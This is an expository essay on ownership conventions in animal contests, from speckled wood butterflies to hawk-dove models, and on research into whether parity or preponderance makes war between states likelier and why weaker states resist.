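In the summer of 1976, Nick Davies studied speckled wood butterflies in Wytham Woods, near Oxford. Males perched in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and waited for females. When another male flew in from the treetops, the two spiraled around each other for a few seconds, and the intruder left. *Revisiting Davies 1978* (Sridhar, 2018) is an interview with Davies about what he did next.

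Davies caught owners in a net, and in every case a new male took over the empty patch. When he released the original owner, he expected it to win the patch back easily, but the newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a minute or two. Captivity did not seem to explain this, because owners that he released onto empty patches quickly settled there again. In about five cases, he slipped a second male onto an occupied patch without the owner noticing. When the two males met, each apparently behaving as the owner, they fought much harder than usual.

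These results closely matched the owner-wins rule, and theorists quickly adopted them as evidence for it. But later field studies of the same species found the opposite. Takeuchi (2016) recounts in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior* that owners that left a patch for a while could retake it from a newcomer.

Some biologists proposed that the warmer male wins, because a male that has been basking in a sunny patch might fly better than one that has just spent time in a net. Davies had not considered this because the males in the treetops were also in the sun. Kemp and Wiklund tested the idea in experiments on two populations in *Residency effects in animal contests* (2004). They rejected it, along with the idea that ownership is an arbitrary convention. They concluded that naturally aggressive males tend to become owners, and that winning then makes them more likely to win again.

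A male's motivation also matters. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, found that males holding a sunny patch in a large enclosure got about twice as many matings as males without one. In a later cage experiment that Leimar and McNamara describe, males that had recently met females near a patch persisted longer and were more likely to win. According to a summary of the experiment on the blog abugblog (2011), time in a sunny patch improved even an initially subordinate male's chances.

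The males may not know that they are competing. Takeuchi points out that butterflies have no weapons, and that nobody has shown that they can reliably tell a flying male from a flying female. He suggests that each male chases the other in the hope that it is a receptive female, and that the one who gives up sooner leaves. This would also explain an odd result in *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly*, where male speckled woods that researchers had painted with a small red mark did better in contests than males with a green one. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* proposes that red made a male less attractive, so its rival gave up the chase sooner. Davies also marked his butterflies with colored spots, and he told Sridhar that he should have checked whether the colors made a difference.

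Davies now thinks he accepted the explanation of an arbitrary convention too quickly. He suspects that ownership usually goes with some real difference in fighting ability. In his study, sunny patches were plentiful and most males got one eventually, so an intruder had little reason to fight for any particular patch.

Great tits seem to value a territory more the longer they have held it. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs removed pairs of these birds and released them after other pairs had moved in. The longer the new pair had been there, the more likely it was to defeat the original pair. Under a pure convention, the length of the new pair's stay should make no difference once both pairs accept the new pair as the owner.

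### Grafen's objection

The hawk-dove game treats the value of the resource (V) and the harm from losing a fight (C) as fixed. Grafen (1987) objects in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that both depend on whether other animals respect ownership. If they do, a territory is worth more, because whoever wins it will probably keep it. Respect for ownership can also cause the desperado effect, in which an animal without a territory fights for one because it may never get one peacefully and so has little to lose.

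Suppose an owner can expect four more offspring, and the loser of a fight dies. If vacant territories are common, an intruder that retreats might expect three offspring. An even fight would give it only 0.5 × 4 = 2, so it should retreat. If vacancies are so rare that a retreating intruder expects only 0.2 offspring, it should fight whenever its chance of winning is above 0.2/4, or 5 percent. Intruders would then stop following the owner-wins rule, or any rule under which they give way just because owners are stronger.

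Grafen's argument applies when territories last a long time, animals need one to breed, and few are vacant. None of these conditions clearly holds for the speckled wood butterfly, whose sunny patches come and go within hours. Grafen concludes that ownership can settle only contests that are not very important to the animals. For instance, male lions might respect each other's claims to a single receptive female because each will have other chances to mate.

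A rule can also last if the animals that lose under it now will win later. Young animals, for example, could give way to older ones because they can expect to win when they are old themselves. Grafen calls a rule divisive if it leaves some animals on the losing side for the rest of their lives, as a rule based on adult size does.

Apparent respect for ownership can also be an illusion. An intruder may enter a territory just to learn whether it is vacant or how strong the owner is, and then leave to look for a better opportunity. An observer would record many easy wins for owners, even if the intruder later fought hard for a territory with a weak owner. But observers can also overlook respect for ownership if they count only fights. Kokko and colleagues cite a study of cichlid fish that did this, leaving out the 95 percent of encounters in which the intruder retreated.

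### How ownership and strength become linked

Kokko and colleagues built a model in which the value of a territory and the risks of fighting for it change with the animals' behavior. Animals without territories can challenge an owner or wait for one to die, and the loser of a fight may die. The reverse rule, in which the intruder wins, is still stable whenever the owner-wins rule is, but the model gives a reason to expect that populations will rarely evolve it.

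When intruders become more aggressive, more of them die in fights. The survivors then have fewer competitors for vacant territories, so waiting for one becomes a better choice, which limits how aggressive intruders become. Owners face no such limit, because a territory with fewer challengers is more worth defending.

The researchers ran the model with 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and rates of encounter, starting each time from a population in which everyone fought. Intruders evolved to respect owners at least some of the time in 592 cases, and everyone kept fighting in 398. The reverse rule, under which owners give way to intruders, evolved in only 10 cases. In those cases, owners died on average 44 times as fast as other animals even without fighting.

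In another version, half of the animals are born strong and always beat weak ones, but no animal knows its own strength or its rival's. Strong animals win territories and keep them, so ownership becomes a rough indicator of strength. In one example, 94 percent of owners and 48 percent of animals without territories are strong, so a randomly chosen intruder would win only about 27 percent of its fights. Intruders challenge owners in about 23 percent of encounters, compared with 40 percent when all animals are equally strong.

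This makes it hard to prove that any real species follows a pure convention. Finding that owners are stronger does not rule out a convention, because strong animals would end up holding territories anyway. In the model, differences in strength mostly reinforce a respect for ownership that would have evolved without them. Kemp and Wiklund's experiments still count against a convention in speckled wood butterflies, and Kokko and colleagues accept that they may not respect ownership at all.

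### When the intruder is much stronger

Ownership and strength can also favor different animals, as when a large intruder meets a small owner. Hammerstein showed in 1981 that ownership can in theory still decide such a contest. In the hawk-dove game, an intruder that would win a fight with probability x should retreat when C/V is greater than x/(1 − x). Large animals could give way to small ones under the same condition.

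| Cost of injury compared with the prize (C/V) | Intruder should retreat if its chance of winning is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

A convention can therefore survive a very large gap in strength, but only if an injury would be far worse than losing the prize. Grafen's argument implies that this is likely only when the prize is a small part of what the animal can expect from the rest of its life.

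The owner's threat to fight also becomes less believable as the gap grows. With V at 2, C at 4 and x at 0.6, an intruder that attacks expects −0.4, while an owner that fights back expects −1.6. The intruder is right to retreat if the owner will fight, but the owner's expected loss from a fight is four times as large.

According to Kokko and colleagues, most studies that compared strength with ownership found that strength had more influence on who won. Ownership had a strong effect most often when the rivals were about the same size, when stronger animals had become the owners, or when holding the place made an animal a better fighter, as a burrow can. Hammerstein's work with Susan Riechert on territorial spiders is one of the cases in which the rivals were similar in size.

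### Possession and dividing lines among people

People also tend to respect possession, and some legal scholars trace property law to the same kind of rule. According to *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, the hawk-dove game cannot explain why no society follows the reverse rule unless owners and intruders differ in some other way. One possible difference is the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to some participants. The owners typically wanted about twice as much to sell a mug as the others would pay for one. If people feel the same way about land, an owner will usually be willing to fight harder for it than an intruder.

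A reputation for defending property can have a similar effect. *Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017) models owners who differ in their willingness to defend their property, and thieves who can learn which owners are dangerous. Thieves evolve to be more cautious, which makes defense more worthwhile, and more defense in turn favors more cautious thieves. Ownership can then persist even if fighting back does little to stop a theft already under way.

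Schelling described a broader kind of convention in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). When people need to coordinate but cannot talk, they often choose an option that stands out, now called a focal point. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they had not agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Their answers depended on shared experience, which people and an AI system might not have.

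Schelling argued that focal points can also limit a war. An army that retreats to a river can make a stand there, because both sides see the river as a natural place to stop. If it retreats past the river, the enemy has no obvious reason to expect it to stop at the next field. A complete ban on a weapon is similarly clear. Both sides in the Second World War could recognize a rule of "no gas" on the battlefield, whereas a rule allowing a little gas would have left it unclear how much was allowed.

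In Fearon's model, a focal point could help two sides choose among the deals that both prefer to war, but it could not make the stronger side accept a deal outside that range. A side that would win nine times in ten and lose little by fighting would rather fight than accept an equal division, even if that is the most obvious deal.

The 38th parallel, which divided Korea after 1945, was a clear line. North Korea crossed it in June 1950, and American-led forces crossed it northward that autumn. Each side crossed when it expected to win the whole country.

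## Is war rarer between states of very unequal power?

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether two states are less likely to fight when they are equally strong or when one is much stronger. Scholars who favor a balance of power, such as Quincy Wright and John Mearsheimer, expect parity to keep the peace because it restrains each state's demands. Blainey and A. F. K. Organski expect preponderance to keep the peace. In Organski's view, a much stronger state can get what it wants without fighting, and a much weaker one would be foolish to fight.

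In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) argues that each school emphasizes only one of two effects of a growing capability gap. The weaker state becomes more willing to accept any given demand, which makes war less likely, but the stronger state knows this and demands more, which makes war more likely. Powell used a model to weigh the two effects and, unlike either school, predicted that the risk of war depends on the mismatch between the distribution of power and the distribution of benefits, meaning what each state already has.

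### When power and benefits don't match

In Powell's model, two states, A and B, make offers and counteroffers about how to divide a territory, and either can attack instead. Both know A's chance of winning, p, and its current share of the territory, q. Each knows its own cost of war but not the other's. In the worked case, any cost between zero and the value of the whole territory is equally likely.

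Suppose A holds half of a territory and would have a 90 percent chance of winning a war for all of it. A would rather fight than keep its half if its losses from war would be worth less than 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 of the territory, and B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that they would be. B could remove the risk of war by offering A 0.9 of the territory, but A would probably accept less.

If war would cost B 0.6, B does best by offering A 0.7. A then attacks only if its own cost is below 0.2, so the risk of war is 20 percent, and the offer is worth 0.14 to B on average. Offering A 0.9 would leave B with 0.1 for certain. Conceding nothing would also be worth 0.1 to B on average, because B would keep its half 60 percent of the time and otherwise fight a war worth 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. If war would cost B only 0.1, B does best by conceding nothing and accepting a 40 percent risk of war. Over all of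 B's possible costs, the average risk is 24 percent.

If g is the gap between p and q, the probability of war is g − g² for g up to one half, and 25 percent for any larger g.

| A's chance of winning (p) | Share A already holds (q) | Mismatch (g) | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 24% |
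| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 25% |

The risk of war is zero when power and benefits match, whatever the two sides believe about each other's costs, as long as neither is risk-seeking. Very unequal states can therefore be safe if the stronger one already has most of what it could win, while equally strong states can be in danger if one of them holds nearly everything. As A gets stronger, the risk stops rising at 25 percent because B then increases its concessions just enough to keep it level. The exact ceiling depends on the assumed costs.

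Other bargaining models give different answers. Powell discusses an unpublished 1992 model of Fearon's in which one state seizes something, the other must accept the loss or fight, and the chance of war is the same at every balance of power. In a model by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, domestic politics fixes the size of each state's demands, and war is least likely when power is uneven. That makes sense, because a stronger state does not ask for more when it has an advantage. The models therefore disagree largely about whether strong states raise their demands to match their strength.

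### Counting wars and measuring power

Researchers usually test these predictions by treating each pair of states in each year as one observation. A world of 190 states has 17,955 pairs, so a few decades produce hundreds of thousands of observations. For each observation, researchers record whether a conflict began between the two states that year. They then estimate how the risk of conflict varies with relative power, allowing for other influences such as a shared border.

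Most of the data come from the Correlates of War, an academic project that began in the 1960s. It defines a war between states as sustained combat between their armed forces with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A militarized dispute requires only that one state threaten, display or use force against another, so disputes are much more common than wars.

The threshold of 1,000 deaths leaves out some very unequal fights. The United States invaded Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989 and removed both governments, but too few soldiers died for either invasion to count as a war. The recorded rate of war between very unequal states may therefore be low partly because the stronger side wins quickly, with few deaths.

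The usual measure of power is the project's Composite Index of National Capabilities (CINC). The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* says that studies of conflict that do not use the index are hard to find. The index averages a state's share of the world total on six measures. The table shows the calculation for two invented states.

| Share of world total | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|
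| Total population | 20% | 3% |
| Urban population | 16% | 4% |
| Military personnel | 15% | 3% |
| Military spending | 4% | 12% |
| Iron and steel production | 2% | 8% |
| Energy consumption | 3% | 6% |
| Index (average of the six) | 10% | 6% |

C has the higher score because it has more people and soldiers, although D spends three times as much on its military and makes four times as much steel. Few generals would be confident that C would win. By this index, China has been more powerful than the United States since the 1990s.

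Because the index uses shares of a world total, new states can also change the scores of existing ones. If several populous, poor colonies became independent and this halved C's and D's shares of population, urban population and soldiers, C's lead over D would fall from 67 percent to 11 percent, even though neither country had changed.

The underlying figures vary in quality too. The compilers took 87 percent of the values for total population directly from a source, but only 44 percent of those for iron and steel. They gave no quality ratings for military personnel or spending.

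### What the studies found

When Powell reviewed the evidence in 1996, the studies contradicted each other. Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss had found parity safer, while Woosang Kim and William Moul had found preponderance safer. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey had found parity safer in the nineteenth century and preponderance safer in the twentieth. Others had found no clear relation.

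Studies that compare individual pairs of states have more often supported the view that very unequal power makes war less likely. Weede (1976), in *Overwhelming Preponderance as a Pacifying Condition Among Contiguous Asian Dyads, 1950–1969*, argued that an ordinary advantage does little and that only a superiority of about ten to one greatly reduces the risk of war. He tested this on neighboring Asian states, which he thought had more irreconcilable conflicts and fewer outside restraints than states elsewhere. The data mostly fitted his claim, but the relation was statistically significant only when he also included other explanations of war.

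Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, examined all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found that war was more likely when neither state was overwhelmingly stronger. This condition ranked fifth of the six that made war more likely. The first four were, in order, sharing a border, having no alliance, lacking an advanced economy and lacking a democratic government. The sixth was the presence of a major power.

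The result for alliances shows why these conditions should be considered together. Allied states were more likely to fight each other when Bremer looked at alliances alone, but less likely once he controlled for the other conditions. One likely reason is that neighbors both ally and fight more often than distant states do. Preponderance still went with a lower risk of war after the same controls, though it was one of the weaker influences.

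Other researchers looked only at states that already had something to fight about. In 1993, Daniel Geller studied 29 pairs of long-standing rivals that had been through 456 militarized disputes between 1816 and 1986. War was about twice as likely under parity, or a shift toward it, as under preponderance or a shift toward preponderance. Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, also concluded that approximate parity encouraged war between great powers in a dispute. He argued that earlier tests were poor because they ignored geography and alliances and mixed ordinary balances of power with nuclear standoffs.

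Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, drew on power transition theory, Organski's account of how a rising state comes to challenge a dominant one, and added a measure of whether the challenger wanted change. They argued that parity gives the challenger an opportunity, and that an unusually large military buildup shows it is willing to use it. They found that the risk of war rose significantly when the two states were near parity and the challenger's buildup exceeded the dominant state's. The pattern appeared among major powers and some minor powers competing for local dominance. This test comes closer to Powell's prediction than a simple comparison of strength does, because a state that arms unusually fast is probably dissatisfied with what it has.

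### Why parity might be dangerous

Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, connects these findings to private information. He argues that states near parity are the most uncertain about what the other side would accept, so they are more likely to enter a militarized dispute. His statistical model lets the unpredictable part of states' behavior vary with the balance of power, and he found the most uncertainty near parity.

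A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined strength, and A's estimate of B's strength may be 20 percent too high or too low.

| A's strength compared with B's | A's possible chance of winning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 45% to 56% | 10 points |
| 10 to 1 | 89% to 93% | 3 points |
| 100 to 1 | 98.8% to 99.2% | 0.4 points |

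An error of a given size in estimating strength matters less as the gap in power grows, so states can usually judge a very large gap more easily than a small one. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect war to be rarer between very unequal states.

The argument that a large power gap reduces uncertainty applies only to uncertainty about who would win. Even when the gap is very large, each side can be unsure of the other's resolve, and in Powell's model that uncertainty causes war. Reed's evidence is limited in a similar way, because both governments may know perfectly well what a researcher cannot predict from public data.

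### Size, distance and a few rivalries

Large states have more neighbors, wider interests and a longer military reach than small ones, so they have more opportunities to fight. In *Gravitating toward War*, Hegre (2008) compares this to gravity, which is stronger between larger and closer bodies. He argues that size and distance are more strongly related to conflict than any other factor in studies of pairs of states, and that most researchers had not properly accounted for size.

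Hegre also finds that conflict is less common when the ratio of power between two states is higher. But when one state grows while the other stays the same, their total power rises along with the ratio, and higher total power raises the risk. As an invented example, suppose one state grows tenfold, which multiplies the risk by ten because of its size and divides it by three because of the greater inequality. The risk would still more than triple. According to Hegre, a one-sided increase in power makes conflict more likely on balance. A comparison of equal pairs with unequal pairs of similar total power could miss this effect.

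Power also weakens with distance, because a state has to move and supply its forces. If a state with eight times its opponent's strength loses half of its usable strength for every 2,000 kilometers, the two would be equal in a war fought 6,000 kilometers away, on the opponent's territory. The usual data would still show the first state as eight times as strong. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that studies of relative power have generally overlooked this loss of strength, and reports that scholars still disagree about whether parity or preponderance causes more disputes.

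The association between parity and conflict may also come from how states form. In 2017, the political scientist Douglas Gibler found that it disappears once the analysis accounts for a few rivalries, or for the conditions in which states formed. New states that emerge side by side often have similar resources, and they may also inherit an unsettled border. They could then fight over the border repeatedly, even if their similar strength had nothing to do with the fighting. This is a serious challenge to studies of disputes such as Reed's. It applies less directly to Moul's great powers, most of which were long established, though a few rivalries could dominate that small group as well.

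The most basic problem is that the usual measure of relative power, the ratio of two states' capabilities, may not show who would win. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well this ratio predicts the outcomes of disputes. It did no better than random guessing, according to PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, a short summary of the article. Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a better predictor from the same data, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score.

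The old ratio may fail to predict winners partly because weak states probably enter disputes mainly when they have some advantage that the index misses, such as an ally or a greater willingness to fight. The disputes that occur are therefore a poor guide to those that were avoided. Even so, if the ratio cannot predict winners, a high ratio does not necessarily mean that both sides know who would win. Most of the studies have therefore tested the theory only loosely.

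Using the new score, Carroll and Kenkel found that conflict is most likely when the state with fewer benefits is much stronger. This fits Powell's model and contradicts the claim that preponderance keeps the peace. It doesn't test the whole model, which also implies a high risk of war when two states are equally strong but one holds nearly all the benefits. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure benefits. Powell pointed out that using Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's measure for risk-neutral states amounts to assuming that every pair began with an equal division.

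### What a peaceful year can mean

A year without war between two very unequal states does not show that the weaker one gave way that year. The two may have nothing to dispute, as with most pairs of distant countries. The weaker state may have conceded long ago, leaving the stronger one no further reason to threaten it. Or it may avoid provoking the stronger one, without ever receiving a demand.

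These possibilities could make inequality look safer than it is. Suppose the stronger state in every unequal pair would win a war with probability 0.9. In nine of every ten pairs it already holds 0.9 of the benefits, and in the tenth it holds only half. By Powell's formula, the average risk of war among these pairs is 2.4 percent. If half of the equal pairs divide the benefits evenly, and one state holds 0.7 of them in the other half, the average risk among equal pairs is 8 percent.

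If two equally strong states divided the benefits evenly and one suddenly became strong enough to win a war nine times in ten, the risk of war between them would rise from zero to 24 percent. A researcher who knew only how strong the states in each pair were would still conclude that unequal pairs are much safer. Powell suggests that the early studies may have disagreed partly because they didn't account for how benefits were already divided.

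Weede studied neighbors with serious conflicts and Geller studied rivals, so their samples include fewer pairs of states with nothing to dispute. But neither choice accounts for concessions made before a dispute begins. If preponderance leads weak states to make such concessions, a study that starts with disputes will also underestimate how often a large gap in power prevents war. A state that capitulates completely may disappear from the data, because once it loses its independence it no longer forms a pair with its conqueror. Researchers who study compellent threats can observe some of these concessions directly, but not those a weaker state makes before it is threatened.

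### Gaps larger than the record covers

The data include some pairs of states with very unequal power, such as the United States and a small island country. But most of these pairs have little to dispute, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if the stronger state wanted something whose loss the weaker state would find intolerable. If researchers had only 300 yearly observations of extremely unequal states in a serious dispute, a true war risk of 1 percent a year would still produce no wars about one time in twenty, even if each year were independent of the others. That risk is many times higher than the average for all pairs.

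A statistical curve can be extended to larger gaps in power than those in the data, but the estimated risk of war then depends on the curve's shape. If each tenfold increase in the ratio of power halved the risk, going from ten to one to a million to one would cut it by a factor of 32. In Powell's model, the risk at either ratio could be zero or close to 25 percent, depending on what the stronger state already had. Both patterns could fit the existing data reasonably well.

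Evidence about pairs is also least useful for understanding a state that could defeat all the others together. In real pairs, the weaker state could usually look for allies, and the stronger one had to consider how other powers would react. These pressures may explain some of the peace between unequal states, and they would be much weaker if no alliance could defeat the stronger state.

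## Why do weaker states start wars or refuse to give in?

Weaker states sometimes attack stronger ones, refuse their demands, or keep fighting when they are losing. A government that attacks has chosen war over what it could keep by staying at peace. A government that refuses a demand may think no war will follow. One that is losing a war has to compare the terms it could get now with the risk of worse terms later.

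### Refusing a demand

In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral. According to the historian Thucydides, the Athenians told the islanders that they could keep their land if they submitted and paid tribute. Neither side doubted that Athens was far stronger. The Melians refused because they saw submission as slavery and hoped that the gods or Sparta would help them. Sparta did not come, and Melos surrendered after a siege. The Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

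The Melians may have thought their chances were better than they were, or they may have valued independence so highly that a small chance of keeping it was enough. Allen and Fordham (2011), in *From Melos to Baghdad*, tested four explanations for such refusals:

- The weaker state doubts that the stronger one will carry out its threat.
- It expects guerrilla resistance to make an occupation cost more than the stronger state's aims are worth.
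- It puts a special value on its sovereignty and territory.
- Its political institutions make the concession hard to deliver.

Tests on two standard datasets, one on militarized disputes and one on international crises, supported the explanations based on doubtful threats and on the value of sovereignty and territory.

A leader who is sure he would lose a war may still refuse a demand if he doubts that the stronger state will attack. Suppose he has a 5 percent chance of staying in power if there is a war, and thinks there is a 70 percent chance of an attack if he refuses. Refusing then gives him a 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 33.5 percent chance of staying in power. If conceding would make him look so weak at home that his chance fell to 30 percent, he should refuse. If he were certain of an attack, refusing would give him only a 5 percent chance, so he should concede. But if the demand is that he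 step down, he should refuse even when he is certain of an attack, because conceding would give him no chance of staying in power.

The political scientist Phil Haun thinks that many demands are of this last kind. In *Coercion, Survival, and War*, he studied 30 crises between 1950 and 2011 in which the United States threatened or used force against a much weaker state. The United States chose coercion, meaning threats or limited force, in 23 of them. Threats alone failed in 13 of the 19 crises in which American leaders tried them. The United States still achieved its main aims in 20 of the 30 crises, partly because it could go on to use more force. Haun's *On Death Ground* (2010), the thesis behind the book, covers 116 cases from 1918 to 2003 and finds that great powers' coercion of weak states worked just over half the time.

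Haun argues that a great power's strength leads it to ask for too much. Because it could win a great deal by war, it will settle only for large concessions, which are more likely to threaten the survival of the weaker state or its rulers. Threats are then unlikely to work while the target can still resist. Days before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, Saddam Hussein rejected an American demand that he leave the country. The Bosnian Serbs refused to give up territory until they had lost it in battle.

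Weaker states are more likely to accept demands that leave the state and its rulers intact. In 1970, Syria sent ground forces into Jordan but withdrew them within days. Jordan was defending itself effectively, and Israel, with American backing, was threatening to send in its air force. Withdrawing did not endanger the Syrian government, but losing its air force to Israel might have.

Haun argues that fear for survival explains failed coercion better than the commitment problem, because great powers have often found ways to make their promises credible, such as bringing other powers into the talks. But the two explanations are hard to separate. In February 1991, Saddam was willing to leave Kuwait over three weeks, but President George H. W. Bush gave him 48 hours. To leave that quickly, the Iraqi army would have had to abandon its heavy weapons and its defenses. Haun counts this as a threat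 to the regime's survival, but the danger came mainly from what foreign or domestic enemies might do afterward.

The stronger side may also want its demand to fail. Before the Gulf War, according to Haun, the White House feared that Saddam would comply and keep his best troops. Haun also thinks that President George W. Bush had already decided on war when he made his demands of Iraq in 2002, and was counting on Iraq's refusal as a justification. Haun counts coercion as a failure whenever the United States abandons it for an invasion, so some of the failures he counts are poor evidence of how stubborn the weaker state was.

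Allen, Bell and Clay (2018) found in *Deadly Triangles* that a regional rivalry can make a minor power either more or less willing to resist a major one. Their examples are Iraq, which was more likely to resist the United States after the September 11 attacks, and Pakistan, which was less likely to.

### Starting a war: Japan in 1941

The weaker side rarely starts a war. The political scientist T. V. Paul counted 20 such wars between 394 BC and 1993, even though he required the stronger side to have only twice the power of the weaker.

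Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that the United States was much stronger. That August, Hideo Iwakuro, an army colonel back from Washington, told officials that America led Japan by about 20 to 1 in steel, 5 to 1 in aircraft and 10 to 1 in overall war potential. The same month, a group of young officials at a government institute simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose a long war.

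Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. When it moved troops into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice stopped the sale of oil. Japan had bought most of its oil from America and had enough in reserve for roughly two years. To restore trade, the United States wanted Japanese forces to leave China and Indochina. The army minister, Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister in October, argued that leaving China would waste the sacrifices made there and endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea.

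Japan's position was also going to get worse. Its navy was about 70 percent as large as America's in late 1941, and Japanese planners expected the American shipbuilding program to reduce that figure to about 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, compared Japan to a patient who was slowly declining and might be saved by a dangerous operation. This reasoning closely resembles the model of preventive war.

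When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, its leaders meant to cripple the US Pacific fleet, seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and hold a ring of islands that the Americans could retake only with heavy losses. They did not plan to conquer the United States. They hoped that Germany would defeat Britain and that the Americans would then prefer a negotiated peace to a long war. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) classes both this attack and Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel as limited-aims strategies, which begin with an offensive but are defensive in purpose.

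Suppose that keeping the empire was worth 1 to Japan's leaders and total defeat was worth 0. If they thought they had a 20 percent chance of a limited victory that would keep the empire, war was worth 0.2. Waiting until the oil ran out might have cut that chance to 2 percent, so fighting now was better than fighting later. But Japan could also have withdrawn from China, so war made sense only if its leaders thought withdrawal was worth less than 0.2. Expected decline therefore explains the timing of Japan's attack, but its leaders thought they had to fight at all because they refused to leave China.

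Japan's leaders judged the industrial gap with the United States fairly accurately but were much more wrong about American resolve, which the attack on Pearl Harbor strengthened. Domestic politics may have made the mistake harder to correct. The navy had justified its budget for decades by preparing to fight the United States, and its commanders were reluctant to say plainly that they could not win.

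Japan also attacked while Britain and the Soviet Union were fighting Germany. *The Paradox of Power Asymmetry* (2017) finds that dissatisfied weaker states were similarly more likely to challenge the United States when it was already busy elsewhere, especially with a war. A weaker state may therefore expect to face only part of a stronger state's total strength.

### Fighting on while losing

Battles give both sides evidence about who is stronger, so a losing government should settle once the outcome is clear. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans accepts this as part of how wars end but argues that leaders also consider what will happen to them personally. *Fighting for Survival* (Goemans 2000) distinguishes leaders who stay in power after a defeat, those who only lose power, and those who also face exile, prison or death.

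Leaders of mixed regimes, which are neither democracies nor full dictatorships, face the greatest danger of punishment for losing a war. A democratic leader who loses usually just leaves office, while a dictator can often suppress his critics and stay. According to the summary in NYPAN's *How the War in Ukraine Might End* (2022), leaders in between are repressive enough to make dangerous enemies but not to control them. Such a leader may "gamble for resurrection," continuing or escalating a losing war because only victory will save him.

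For example, suppose a leader values staying in power at 1, losing power without punishment at 0, and losing power with punishment at −1. He can accept a moderate defeat now, or fight on with a 10 percent chance of victory and a 90 percent chance of a disaster for which he would be punished under any kind of government. Fighting on is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

| Government | What follows a moderate defeat | Value of settling | Value of fighting on | Leader's better choice |
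|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | Stays in power | 1 | −0.8 | Settle |
| Democracy | Loses office | 0 | −0.8 | Settle |
| Mixed regime | Loses office and faces punishment | −1 | −0.8 | Fight on |

The mixed regime's leader already knows he will probably lose, so better information about the enemy's strength would not persuade him to stop, but a believable offer of safety might.

Later research supports the general idea that leaders are less willing to concede when they fear what will happen to them if they lose. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans 2010) presents a model in which leaders concede more readily when the outcome has less effect on their hold on office and when losing office is less dangerous. Debs and Goemans report that the model correctly predicts which kinds of nondemocratic government become involved in wars. Prorok studied civil wars from 1980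 to 2010 and found that leaders who bore responsibility for a war were less likely to end it or make concessions. These leaders were also more likely than others to be punished if the war went badly.

Chiozza and Goemans argue that leaders who expect a coup or a revolution have little to lose by starting a conflict, whereas those who expect to leave office through an election have much more.

A leader's security is sometimes hard to judge. Goemans treats Saddam Hussein after the Gulf War as a dictator who could end a war when he needed to, because he killed anyone who criticized him. Haun thinks Saddam refused the 1991 ultimatum partly because a humiliating retreat might bring a revolt. Shia and Kurdish Iraqis did rebel after the war, and Saddam crushed them, so each account fits part of what happened.

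Even leaders who do not fear punishment themselves may fight on because they distrust the enemy. In 1940, with France falling, some British leaders wanted to explore terms with Hitler. According to Rorotoko, a website about scholarly books, Winston Churchill expected Germany to demand the British navy and colonies, after which Britain could do nothing if Hitler broke the agreement.

### How often does the weaker side win?

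A weaker state has a better reason to resist if weaker states often win. Arreguín-Toft measures each side's power by multiplying its population by the number of people in its armed forces. He then halves the stronger side's figure, since it usually has commitments elsewhere, and includes a war in his study if the result is at least five times the weaker side's figure. In 1965, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. Even after the halving, the United States was about 50 times as strong by this measure.

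Arreguin-Toft's later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, covers about 200 wars since 1800, including colonial wars and wars against rebels. The weaker side won 28.5 percent of them, and its share of victories rose from 11.8 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 51.2 percent in the second half of the twentieth.

The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that the weaker side wins because it is fighting for survival and so cares more. In his account, the stronger side's survival is not at stake, so its public or political elite eventually tires of the war. Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often care a great deal about wars far from home, and that Mack's theory does not explain why weak sides have won increasingly often.

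Arreguín-Toft argues that strategy matters more than power. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one targets its will to fight, for example through guerrilla warfare or the bombing of civilians. If both sides use the same approach, the stronger side's advantage in resources decides the war quickly. If they use opposite approaches, the weaker side can avoid the enemy's main strength and drag the war out. In his data for 1800 to 1998, the stronger side won 76 percent of wars in which the approaches matched, and the weaker side won 63 percent of the others. Wars with opposite approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for the rest.

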